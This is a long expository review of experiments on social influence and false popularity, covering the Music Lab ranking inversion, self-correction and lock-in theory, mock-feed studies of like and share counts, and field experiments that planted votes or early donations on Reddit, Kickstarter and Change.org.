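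Salganik and Watts tested false popularity directly in a fourth experiment, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. After 752 visitors had built up a genuine ranking, the researchers made several copies of the market. One kept the true counts. In two others, they reversed the ranking by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and the 47th, and so on. From then on, real downloads added to the false counts. About 2,000 people visited each of these copies, and about 4,000 others saw no counts.

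Salganik and Watts concluded that the false popularity became real for most songs, but that the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a whole. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt put more weight on the recovery in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the song that lost its place was the better one, judging by the independent visitors' choices. Van de Rijt found that the false advantage shrank in all 20 pairs, in both worlds, and that in most of them people downloaded the better song more often after the swap. Even the song moved from first place to last overtook its replacement among the second half of visitors, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

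These accounts are compatible because a running total changes slowly. A song that starts 50 downloads behind and then gains 100 while its rival gains 80 is still 30 behind. The chart would still show the false ranking, although most new listeners had stopped following it.

The swap also reduced downloads overall, as the totals in Salganik's data release show:

| What visitors saw | Visitors | Songs heard per person | Heard songs downloaded | Downloads per person |
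|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 2,015 | 7.2 | 20.1% | 1.44 |
| Inverted counts, world 1 | 2,014 | 6.2 | 17.6% | 1.09 |
| Inverted counts, world 2 | 1,970 | 6.4 | 17.1% | 1.10 |
| No counts | 3,997 | 7.5 | 16.9% | 1.27 |

People who saw the inverted ranking downloaded about 24 per cent fewer songs than people who saw the true one, and about 14 per cent fewer than people who saw no counts. They also tried fewer songs than people who saw true counts, and were less likely to want the ones they heard. False popularity can therefore increase human activity around the promoted item while reducing it across the platform, so a researcher who tracked only the promoted item would miss the overall decline.

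The inversion is the closest laboratory match to purchased likes, but it was much more drastic than most purchases. Buying likes raises one post's count, while the inversion changed nearly the whole chart at once and took away the best songs' high counts, which probably explains much of the fall in downloads.

### Why false leads usually shrink

Van de Rijt argues that a crowd can strongly influence people without its mistake lasting. Suppose option A is the worse of two, meaning that fewer than half of people would choose it without knowing what others chose. A's lead can last only if the next person's probability of choosing A is at least as high as A's share of the choices so far. If 90 per cent have chosen A and this leads 70 per cent of newcomers to do the same, the influence is large, but A's share still falls. As A's lead shrinks, fewer newcomers choose it. Van de Rijt uses the term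 self-correction for a better option's tendency to regain ground after a worse one takes an early lead.

In his example, only 15 per cent of people would choose A on their own, but 95 per cent of the early choosers happen to pick it. If newcomers weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, 55 per cent of the first group choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If that group is as large as the early one, A's overall share falls to 75 per cent, and fewer than half of the next group choose it.

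Suppose the example starts with 100 early choices and the display updates after each new one. On average, newcomers begin to favour B after about 30 have chosen, but A keeps its false lead on the display until about 420 have chosen. With 1,000 early choices, both numbers are ten times as large. Self-correction may therefore come too late for a post that people stop reading after a day, and van de Rijt accepts that someone who can manipulate the displayed numbers may benefit from a temporary effect.

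Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies and again found that influence was too weak to sustain itself. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments of the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when everyone before them had given it. This fell to 9 per cent if even one other person gave the right answer. In a wine tasting, only 17 per cent of participants rated a wine spoiled with vinegar above an untainted one after learning that four earlier tasters had all done so. Showing people that a petition had more than a million signatures, instead of fewer than 100, raised the share willing to sign from 62 to 67 per cent.

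The original Music Lab experiments also showed signs of self-correction. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking in the independent world. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the worlds that showed the songs in a grid, it was between 0.57 and 0.69 in the earlier half and between 0.73 and 0.81 in the later half. A random sample of independent visitors' downloads had a correlation of 0.79, so the later figures could hardly have been higher. In the one exception, a world that showed the songs ranked, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. A song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead there of the song that came first in all the other worlds.

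Salganik and Watts thought that running the experiments for longer would not have changed the results much, because their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. But those measures are based on market share, while van de Rijt's argument is about ranking. If the best song gets 8 per cent of downloads in one world and 16 per cent in another, its market share is unpredictable even though it ranks first in both. Influence can therefore make good songs far more successful than their appeal warrants without making bad songs win.

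To test whether self-correction would eventually be complete, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They made seven choices, each between two options, on subjects such as wallpaper, music, fictional presidential candidates and environmental ideas. Between 31 and 41 per cent of people who saw no counts chose the less popular option. For another group, he started that option with a false count of 100 to 138 choices and its rival with only 7 to 9, giving it about 93 per cent of the total. About half of the first 100 people then chose the inferior option. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and the remaining participants, more than 3,000, preferred the better option in all seven cases.

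This is strong evidence against the idea that people will follow any large number indefinitely. But everyone in the experiment saw both options side by side, whereas a social media user sees only what friends share and what the ranking system selects. Van de Rijt tested a version of this restriction with about 550 people. For each participant, the software picked two earlier choices at random, from both the real and the invented ones, and offered only the options that appeared in those two choices. If both were A, it recorded A without asking the participant. The inferior option kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the presidential candidates and the environmental ideas.

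Limited exposure is powerful because it allows a small advantage to grow. Let x be A's current share and q the probability that someone who is offered both options picks A. The next recorded choice is A with probability x² + 2x(1 − x)q, which is greater than x whenever q is greater than one half. So if the false count persuades even 51 per cent of those offered both options to pick A, A's share keeps growing. When everyone can see both options, persuading 51 per cent is far from enough to sustain a lead of 93 per cent.

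### Opinions that switch parties

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, found early leads that persisted even though everyone could choose freely. They asked Americans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten worlds, participants also saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far, in blue text for Democrats or red for Republicans. Participants in the other two worlds did not see this information.

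The 2,271 participants in the main version were far more divided along party lines when they had this information. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties' rates of agreement was 29 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the worlds without it. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree varied from world to world. For instance, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the reverse happened in two others.

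The responses of a world's first ten participants predicted where the parties would end up much better than the issue itself did. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later, while the results in the worlds with and without party information correlated at only 0.18. A few coordinated accounts posing as party supporters might therefore be able to decide which party takes which side of a new issue, if they act before anyone else. This is an extrapolation, because Macy and colleagues included no such accounts.

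In another version, 2,310 people could win 100 dollars by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with a statement. They also had to explain their own party's position before giving their opinion. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen copying, but copying seems to have weakened, perhaps because the extra tasks made people think about the statement itself. In this version, the first ten participants predicted the outcome less well (a correlation of 0.42) than the worlds without party information did (0.69).

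Macy and colleagues looked for the self-correction that van de Rijt had described and found no sign of it in either version, although they could not rule it out over a longer run. They attribute this to participants learning which party was ahead but not by how much. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song narrows the gap that the next visitor sees, so the pressure to conform gradually eases. But a red label looks the same whether Republicans lead by one point or by forty, so dissenters have no visible effect until they overturn the lead. A trending list gives a similar cue if the platform doesn't show how narrowly a topic qualified.

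### The condition for a lasting false lead

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, including van de Rijt, 2024) explains why an inferior option's lead fades in some experiments and lasts in others. People may be influenced partly by the mere fact that an option is ahead, although many models assume that influence grows smoothly with the size of a majority. The marginal majority effect, M, is the jump in the probability of choosing an option as its share passes from just under half to just over half. The difference in appeal, d, is how much more likely people are to choose the better option when the two are equally popular. If M is greater than d, the inferior option can keep a lead permanently, which the researchers call lock-in.

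Suppose people choose A 45 per cent of the time and B 55 per cent when the two are tied, so d is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that they respond only to which is ahead, and that M is 16 points. Half of the jump lies on each side of the tie, so people choose A 53 per cent of the time when it leads and 37 per cent when it trails. An operator now adds 100 fake votes for A before anyone else has voted. A's displayed share gradually falls from 100 per cent towards 53, but it tends to stay above half, so most people keep choosing A. Out of every 1,000 real people, 530 choose A, compared with 370 if B had been ahead, and the operator gains those 160 choices without doing anything more.

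Now suppose M is only 6 points. People choose A 48 per cent of the time when it leads and 42 per cent when it trails, so the false lead slowly shrinks. The totals are level only after about 2,500 real choices, when each option has about 1,300 votes, including the fake ones. By then, even though its lead is gone, A has gained about 150 real votes because of the 100 fake votes, compared with what it would have received if B had been in the lead.

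Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments. An inferior option finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where M was greater than d, and for 5 of the other 29. The theory establishes only that lock-in is possible when M exceeds d, so the low rate in the other cases is an empirical finding. The agreement is impressive, but 19 of the cases of lock-in came from Macy's experiment, whose participants saw only which side was ahead. Some of the other leads might have disappeared in longer runs, since those worlds had only 100 participants.

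In van de Rijt's own experiment, five of the seven questions showed jumps of 7 to 23 points, but the options in the questions with large jumps also differed greatly in appeal. If the options had been more evenly matched, some false leads would probably have lasted. In the third experiment, a quiz, the jump was largest for geometry questions, which require knowledge many people lack, and smaller for visual puzzles that people could judge for themselves. A false count may therefore have its most lasting effect on technical claims that readers cannot check, especially when the alternatives seem about equally plausible.

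### How real operations differ

The researchers set their false counts only once, but a real operator can add more fake votes whenever the lead shrinks. In the example where only 15 per cent of people would choose A on their own, the operator would have to supply about 36 per cent of all votes throughout the campaign to keep A's displayed share at 60 per cent. At that level, 37.5 per cent of real people would choose A. This may be feasible for a post with 500 likes but not for one with five million. The platform can also remove fake votes, whereas those in these experiments stayed in the count permanently.

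Participants also had no particular reason to suspect the numbers. They were closer to the buyers in the herding models who believe everyone is honest than to those who know the share of fakes, so the experiments don't show how people discount numbers they think someone has bought.

Participants had very little at stake in these choices. A Music Lab visitor lost a few minutes to a bad download, and van de Rijt paid his participants one dollar whatever they chose. People who share a political claim under their own names can lose some standing with friends, which might make them either more careful about the claim or more anxious to see that others have shared it first. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and press coverage add to it and people can talk to each other. Researchers have since planted votes on a live site and repeated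 Music Lab with AI agents, but neither approach fully reproduces the conversations among friends that Music Lab left out.

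## Experiments with like and share counts on mock feeds

A mock feed is an imitation social media page made for an experiment. Software assigns the counts at random and participants cannot change them, whereas in the repeated markets, participants' choices produced the popularity that later participants saw. One person might see a headline with 8 likes while another sees the same headline with 90. On a real platform, the more appealing headline usually has the higher count, so readers could be responding to either the count or the headline. Random assignment removes this correlation, so if people share posts more often when the counts are higher, the counts are the cause.

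*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a paper on research methods, distinguishes simulated feeds from simpler surveys that show people posts and ask if they would share them. A simulated feed can record what people click, not only what they say they would do. But participants know they are in an experiment, and they see little of the social context that surrounds a real post. A high count on a mock feed also doesn't bring a post more viewers, so in the earlier example of post A, these experiments could detect the 25 shares from copying alone but not the 20 from extra exposure.

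### A game about trustworthy news

*Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) analysed 19 months of play on Fakey, an online news game. Each round has ten real articles, five from mainstream outlets and five from websites that fact-checkers or news organisations had flagged as unreliable. Each article is shown with a single combined count of likes and shares, of up to a million. Players can share, like, fact-check or skip an article. They earn points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others.

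The roughly 8,600 players liked or shared an article more often, and fact-checked it less often, the more popular it appeared. For low-credibility articles, the displayed number had a correlation of 0.97 with the rate of liking and sharing and −0.97 with the rate of fact-checking. For mainstream articles, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.62.

The correlations of 0.97 don't measure the size of the effect. Avram and colleagues grouped articles by their displayed number, calculated an average rate for each group, and compared the groups' order by displayed number with their order by average rate. If sharing rose from 10 to 10.6 per cent in six equal steps as the displayed number increased, the correlation would be 1.

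It is also uncertain whether the counts had more influence on low-credibility articles. A separate test compared each player's behaviour at low, medium and high counts. For liking and sharing, the test statistic was larger for low-credibility articles (417, against 162 for mainstream ones), but for fact-checking it was larger for mainstream articles (576 against 214). These statistics are not effect sizes either, but they don't suggest that high counts discourage fact-checking mainly on low-credibility articles.

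Players are also scored, so one who has never heard of a website might reasonably treat 400,000 likes as a clue that it is a mainstream outlet. Pressing "share" is then more like answering a quiz question than passing on news.

### A feed without points

Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, built a feed that was not part of a game. They asked 628 Americans, recruited through the survey website Prolific, to scroll through 120 posts and like or share any they wanted. Ninety of the posts were news items, drawn from a pool that was half true and half false, and the rest were opinion pieces and tabloid stories. One group saw random numbers of likes and shares on every post, and a control group saw no numbers.

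Among people who saw numbers, the estimated probability of sharing a post was

0.054 + 0.007 × ln(1 + displayed shares)

For a post displaying no shares, the logarithm is zero and the probability of sharing is 5.4 per cent. For a post displaying nine shares, the logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, which adds 1.6 percentage points and brings the probability to 7.0 per cent. That increase is about 30 per cent of the base rate.

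The formula is unreliable for large counts. Epstein and colleagues' settings imply that a typical post displayed about 20 likes and between one and four shares, so their data provide almost no evidence about how the effect of 1,000 shares differs from that of 10,000.

Higher counts raised the sharing of true and false news by about the same amount. But participants who saw counts were better at telling the two apart than the control group, which saw none. Calculations from the published coefficients show that the control group shared about 6.4 per cent of the true news it saw and 5.4 per cent of the false news, compared with 7.4 and 4.8 per cent among participants who saw counts. Epstein and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the counts made people more engaged and attentive, though they did not measure attention directly.

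Total sharing hardly differed between the group that saw counts and the control group, which did not, possibly because a very low count puts people off. Posts shown with zero shares did slightly worse than the average post in the control group. The counts may therefore have moved sharing from some posts to others without adding much to the total.

### Why the two studies disagree

Avram and colleagues concluded that platforms should rethink displaying engagement numbers, while Epstein and colleagues found that displaying them improved what people shared. Much of this conflict arises because the Fakey study by Avram and colleagues had no control group without engagement numbers. Its results show that a high number leads to more sharing than a low one, but not what would happen if the numbers were removed.

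The studies also differ over whether dubious news benefits more from a high count. Epstein and colleagues attributed this difference to Fakey's fact-check button, which reminds players of accuracy on every article. Other experiments have found that such reminders change what people are willing to share. Avram and colleagues accepted that the game led players to expect misinformation, but saw no reason for this to distort their results about counts. Nobody ran the same feed with and without the button to test this explanation. The game's points probably matter as much as the button, since they give players a reason to use the count as a clue.

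Other differences could also contribute. Most of Fakey's players had found the news literacy game through publicity and chosen to play it, while Prolific's participants were paid to take part. Fakey showed engagement counts of up to a million. Avram and colleagues also judged articles by their publisher, while Epstein and colleagues judged each item separately. Judging by publisher can misclassify articles because an unreliable website sometimes publishes a true story.

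The second study was also too imprecise to rule out the pattern in the first. Epstein and colleagues did not detect a difference between the effects on true and false news. But they estimated a coefficient of 0.008 for false news, and within their margin of error, the effect on true news could be anywhere from a quarter as large to more than twice as large.

The disagreement matters less for coordinated amplification, because someone who buys likes can raise a post's count but can't control whether the platform displays it, and both studies found that a higher count led to more sharing of unreliable news.

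### Readers who already have an opinion

The effect can disappear when readers know the speaker or have already made up their minds about the subject. In *Political predispositions, not popularity*, Pedersen, Anspach and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,012 Danes in spring 2017. Each respondent saw two invented Facebook posts, one calling for more support for veterans and one for tighter limits on immigrants' access to assistance. The researchers randomly attributed each post to the prime minister or the leader of the largest opposition party, and showed it with either 2–3 likes or about 960.

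The number of likes made no detectable difference to whether people said they would like, comment on or share either post. Party sympathy had a large effect. When the veterans post appeared under the opposition leader's name, the probability of a like rose from 15.5 per cent among people fairly cool towards her party to 30 per cent among those fairly warm towards it.

The null result for likes is informative because the sample was large. About 4 per cent of respondents said they would share the veterans post, and with some 1,500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. Epstein and colleagues' formula, extrapolated over the same range, would predict a rise of three or four points. The study could still have missed an effect of one point.

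Perhaps Danes learned little from the like counts that they didn't already know. A prime minister's post normally collected about 960 likes in 2017, and Pedersen and colleagues chose the low count of two to match a post that had just gone up. Readers may have taken it to mean that the post was new rather than unpopular. An unknown account has no established reputation, so its like count could matter more.

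Two critical comments under the veterans post reduced the share of people willing to like it from 22.5 per cent to 17.2 per cent. Critical comments had no significant effect on the immigration post, where more people presumably had firm views. An operator who wants to damage a post may therefore achieve more with a few hostile comments than with hundreds of likes on a rival post.

Popularity seems to do even less to change what people believe. Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship?*, showed mock tweets to 1,000 American adults and 803 teenagers. They expected teenagers to be especially sensitive to popularity. High engagement numbers changed credibility ratings by −0.02 points on a five-point scale among adults and by +0.05 among teenagers, neither reliably different from zero. Disagreeing with a tweet lowered its credibility rating by more than a point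 in both groups. High engagement numbers also did not move either group's policy views towards the tweet's position.

Those tweets were about subjects such as the minimum wage and marijuana. Participants had stated their opinions on each subject just beforehand, which may have made them less willing to change them. In Macy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, early opinions had a lasting influence on issues that most people had never considered.

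Conzo et al. (2023) tested a newer subject, the trade-off between public health and the economy during the first summer of COVID-19. They showed 1,384 people in Ireland, Italy and the United States six tweets by strangers, three for each side, and gave one side's tweets far more likes and retweets. Average policy views did not change. Only about a third of participants answered correctly when asked afterwards which side had received more likes.

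People who spent at least an hour a day on Facebook or Twitter did shift towards the popular side, by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those who also answered the question correctly, about a tenth of all participants, the shift was 0.38. Noticing the likes was not random, so these people may differ from the rest in other ways, and the larger shift does not establish that likes persuade the few people who notice them. In a further American group, the researchers first asked about the likes on an unrelated tweet to make people pay attention to such numbers. This removed the effect among heavy users, perhaps because the question made them suspicious.

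A post's apparent source can matter much more than its like and share counts. *What makes us unwittingly share climate misinformation online*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes an experiment in which attributing a post to an expert raised willingness to share it from 3.54 to 4.53 on a seven-point scale. This fits the prediction from herding models that a single account posing as an expert could have as much influence as many anonymous ones.

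A high like count can also lead people to comment. Molina, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reading, Commenting and Sharing of Fake News*, let 171 people browse eight articles on an imitation of Facebook for five minutes. Participants were more likely to like real articles and to comment on false ones. In a follow-up with 284 people, seeing many likes on a false story made some readers uneasy, which encouraged them to comment. Ranking systems often count comments as engagement, so fake likes could help a post by making readers uneasy enough to comment on it.

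### Hiding the numbers

Platforms have run their own versions of Epstein and colleagues' comparison by hiding counts from users. Fortune (2019) reported that Instagram began hiding likes in Canada in May 2019 and then extended the test to six more countries, including Brazil and Japan. Epstein and colleagues note that the company ultimately found little effect. The artist Ben Grosser objects in *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that the test left every other number on the interface in place, so users still had plenty of popularity cues. One would expect such a partial change to have a small effect even if counts have a strong influence.

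Groups of users sometimes coordinate to drive up the dislikes on a creator's YouTube videos. In an experiment, YouTube (2021) kept the dislike button but hid the count, and found that these attacks became less common. It then hid dislike counts across the site. Tubefilter's *Want to know why YouTube hid dislikes?* (2024) describes research led by Marita Freimane at the University of Zurich, which found that female creators received 21 per cent fewer dislikes after the change.

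The fall could have occurred because ordinary viewers no longer saw others' dislikes and joined in, or because attackers could no longer watch the count rise. YouTube's announcement points towards the second explanation, which doesn't involve a bandwagon effect among viewers. Hiding a count can therefore reduce manipulation even where the count has little influence on ordinary viewers.

In June 2024, X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing the public who had liked a post but kept like counts visible. If worry about reputation had been holding people back, likes should have risen on posts that are awkward to endorse openly. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, using 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They compared the accounts of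 groups such as politicians, alleged extremists and OnlyFans performers with those of actors, singers and gamers, and compared likes with reposts, which remained public. Neither comparison showed a detectable increase in likes.

The fear of being seen does not seem to hold back many likes on X. Automated accounts make the test less clear, because they have no reputation to lose, and the more of the likes they supplied, the harder it would be to detect any change among humans. The test also does not show how people respond to the count itself, which did not change.

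### From saying to doing

Most of these experiments record hypothetical behaviour. Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues, for example, clicked "share" knowing that nobody would receive the post. To defend such measures, Epstein's team and Pedersen's team both cite a 2020 study by Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, which found that the headlines people in surveys say they would share are also shared more on Twitter.

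This is reassuring about the choice of headlines, but the effect of a count may not carry over. People might prefer the same headlines in both settings and still care about likes in only one of them. Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 X users how willing they would be to like various posts in public and in private. Some reported being modestly more willing in private, yet likes on the platform did not rise. This gap is a small warning and suggestive at most, since the average survey answer did not change significantly either.

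Mock feeds could overstate or understate the effect of like counts. A survey that shows one post in the middle of a screen makes its like count easier to notice than it would be in everyday phone use. But a mock feed also leaves out participants' friends, which removes most of the reason to fit in.

Like counts can affect liking and clicking differently. Huang and Lin (2026), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, summarise an experiment with adverts on a real platform. Displaying a first like made users more likely to like an advert and to click on it. Further likes increased liking but not clicking. Their explanation is that people click to learn about the product but like an advert partly to fit in. If so, purchased likes may attract more likes without getting many more people to read the content.

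### Small effects on a large platform

People share posts far more readily on mock feeds than when they are scrolling past hundreds of posts, so the proportional increase is a safer guide to the effect on a real platform than the increase of 1.6 percentage points. If 0.2 per cent of a post's 100,000 viewers would normally share it, a 30 per cent increase would add 60 shares to the usual 200, whereas an increase of 1.6 percentage points would add 1,600.

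Even this assumes that the operator can keep the count at ten times what it would otherwise be. The table applies Epstein and colleagues' formula to an operator who adds nine fake shares to posts that already have some genuine ones. The numbers in the last row are well above those that most of their participants saw.

| Genuine shares on display | Sharing rate without fakes | Sharing rate with nine fake shares | Proportional increase |
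|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 7.0% | 30% |
| 10 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

A fixed purchase therefore does most of its work on an obscure post in its first minutes and very little on a popular one.

Early gains can still grow if the new shares lead to others, as in a simple contagion. Suppose each share leads to 0.5 more on average. If a visible count raises the sharing rate by 30 per cent throughout, that average rises to 0.65, and the total from one initial share rises from 2 to about 2.9. If the average is already 0.8, the same increase raises it to 1.04, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people to reach. An effect too small to notice in most posts could therefore greatly extend the reach of the few that are already close to spreading on their own, although the table suggests that a 30 per cent boost would rarely last long enough to do so.

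Fake likes may also influence the person who receives them. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, argue that likes reward people for sharing attention-grabbing posts, accurate or not, and that reducing misinformation requires changing those rewards. Someone whose exaggerated claim attracts 200 purchased likes may well write another. Participants on a mock feed receive no likes for what they share, so these experiments cannot measure how much human activity fake likes prompt in this way.

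## Field experiments on live platforms

In a field experiment, researchers intervene on a platform that people already use for their own purposes. Users don't know that researchers are studying them, so they have no reason to act like participants. Unlike on a mock feed, what they share reaches real friends, and the platform's ranking system reacts to their votes. If researchers add a fake vote to a random selection of posts, they can use the untouched posts to estimate H₀, the number of votes the selected posts would have received anyway, which can't be determined from a single post's record.

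Researchers lose some control in return. They rarely know who saw a fake vote, and the platform may change its rules or block their accounts partway through. They also usually don't ask for consent, since people who knew which votes were fake would react differently. The lack of consent can cause resentment. Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts* describes how a consulting firm's researchers manipulated votes on the discussion site Reddit, failed to report it to the moderators, and apologised the following year. Their fake accounts easily promoted posts in a small forum but had less success in a large, busy one.

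### A single false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published the best-known of these experiments in 2013. They worked with a news discussion site similar to Reddit, which they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, their software gave some new comments a random first vote, up or down, and left the others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Most were controls. According to a newspaper report republished by Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments received a false upvote and 1,942 received a false downvote.

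A false upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to add a genuine one. For example, if 5 per cent of viewers would normally upvote a comment, about 6.6 per cent would do so after the false vote. In the end, comments with a false upvote scored 25 per cent higher on average than untreated comments and were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high score.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that this site sorted comments by recency, not popularity. A false vote therefore couldn't move a comment up the page, so extra exposure through ranking doesn't explain the result. This makes the experiment unusually clear evidence of copying outside the laboratory.

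Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the extra upvotes came from the false votes attracting different types of people, such as more generous voters. Instead, the same groups of users cast a larger proportion of upvotes. Muchnik and his colleagues could test this because they had records of the same users voting on many comments. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion explains at least part of the effect, although a vote can also change because someone wants to go along with others.

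### Why the false downvotes failed

False downvotes had no clear effect on final scores because they attracted both more downvotes and more upvotes, which cancelled out. Suppose a comment would normally receive nine upvotes and one downvote, for a score of 8. If a false downvote leads to one more of each, genuine downvotes double, but the score from genuine votes is still 8.

Aral's explanation is that people are more sceptical of negative judgments and step in to correct them. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry would make more sense if the site had a general positive bias. Taylor notes that both kinds of false vote drew attention to comments and led to more voting. On a site where most votes are positive, that attention would produce extra upvotes even if nobody thought a comment had been treated unfairly.

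False upvotes led to herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on comments about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody has a good explanation for this. It doesn't fit easily with the quiz results of Gelastopoulos and colleagues, in which the majority had the most influence on questions that required specialised knowledge. Those results would suggest that economics and IT are at least as susceptible as politics. The differences between topics may also be less sharp than they look, since the 4,049 upvoted comments average fewer than 600 per topic, and an effect could easily go undetected in a group of that size.

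### Boosting posts on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger tested the effect of single votes on Reddit, which ranks posts by score. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It added the vote at a random time within the first hour. Four days later, the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

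Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02 per cent on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5.15 per cent. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) gives the same figures, but it reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

Collins reports in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* that upvoted posts averaged just over 32 points, so one fake vote brought in about three extra points on average. Few posts gained close to that many. More than half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most of the effect came from posts that were already doing well. An upvoted post was 7.9 per cent more likely than an untreated one to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6 per cent more likely to reach 2,000. Very few posts get that far, so these percentages are much less certain than the direction of the effect.

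Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain to visibility. A higher score moves a post up the rankings, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. If this explanation is right, the voters need not have been copying anyone. A post that moves up also pushes others down, so the experiment shows how much a fake vote helps one post, but not whether it increases voting on the site as a whole.

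The researchers expected immediate votes to have a larger effect than late ones, but for posts, a vote cast after an hour had almost as large an effect. This weakens the case that an operator must act in the first few minutes. However, an hour is still early in the life of many posts, and the experiment did not test longer delays.

A parallel experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments produced almost the opposite of what Muchnik and his colleagues found. An upvote did not significantly raise a comment's average score, although tests comparing the whole range of scores detected a difference. A downvote reduced the average by 37.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that ranking explains this as well. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion one early downvote could hide a comment from most readers before anyone could correct it.

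There may also be a problem with the comment data. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but 35,704 comments received an upvote, 31,830 received a downvote and 28,952 received neither. Gaps that large would almost never arise by chance. Either the program did not assign treatments equally or comments dropped out of the data at different rates, and uneven dropout could have distorted the results. The three groups of posts, by contrast, were almost the same size.

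The conflict between the two comment experiments is weak evidence that either result is wrong, because the Reddit study was not an exact repeat. The sites ranked comments differently, and Reddit had no real equivalent of the other site's friendship network. But the Reddit study does show that users can't be counted on to correct false downvotes.

### Early success as a gift

In 2014 van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil published experiments on four sites where people compete for support. They gave a randomly chosen group an early success and then counted only the support that other people added. *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) describes the designs, and the State University of New York reports results for three of the sites.

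| Site | Sample | Gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 projects | A donation | 39% received another donation | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 77% received that rating from others | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors | An award | 31% received another award | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 petitions | 12 signatures | 52% received another signature | 66% |

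On Kickstarter, the average number of later donations rose from 1.11 to 2.49. Reviews on Epinions later received an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 in the control group.

Some of these gifts did more than make their recipients look popular. A Kickstarter donation brings a project closer to its funding goal, and a Wikipedia award may encourage an editor to do more work that deserves an award. The researchers themselves considered all the Epinions reviews very helpful. The results are good evidence that early success leads to more success, but people following a crowd may account for only part of the effect.

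The first donation seems to have mattered most. In a second Kickstarter experiment, the researchers gave projects nothing, one donation of 1 per cent of their goal, or four donations of that size from separate donors. Another donor then contributed to 32 per cent of the projects given nothing, 74 per cent of those given one donation, and 87 per cent of those given four. The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. It may still be real, but it is clearly smaller than the difference between none and one. Epstein and colleagues found a similar pattern on their mock feed, where each additional share had less effect than the one before.

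### What 59 signatures can do

The petition result was the weakest of the four. The petitions that received 12 signatures gained an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger version, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They wrote 400 petitions for higher taxes on the rich, tailored to the 50 US states, and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures.

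This experiment handled consent more carefully than most. Change.org approved it, and the early signatures came from 60 students and staff who supported the petitions and had agreed to let their names be used. But people who later came across the petitions didn't know they were part of an experiment.

The experiment also separated the effect of copying from the effect of greater exposure. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's homepage or its list of popular petitions, so a higher count could attract more signatures only by influencing people who had already found the page.

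Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one person who signed 321. Among people who signed only one, the average number of later signatures per petition rose steadily with the number of initial signatures, from 0.47 for petitions that started with 5 to 0.81 for those that started with 59. Van de Rijt and colleagues calculate that it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra signature. With repeat signers included, the effect was not statistically significant.

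The researchers' conclusion that the effect is too small to matter even for much more popular petitions depends on how the effect scales. If each initial signature adds a fixed 0.006 signatures, as in their calculation, the effect stays negligible. But the increase from 0.47 to 0.81 is 72 per cent, and if the count raises each visitor's probability of signing by a fixed proportion, it could produce many signatures on a petition with a large audience. These petitions attracted too little interest to determine which is right.

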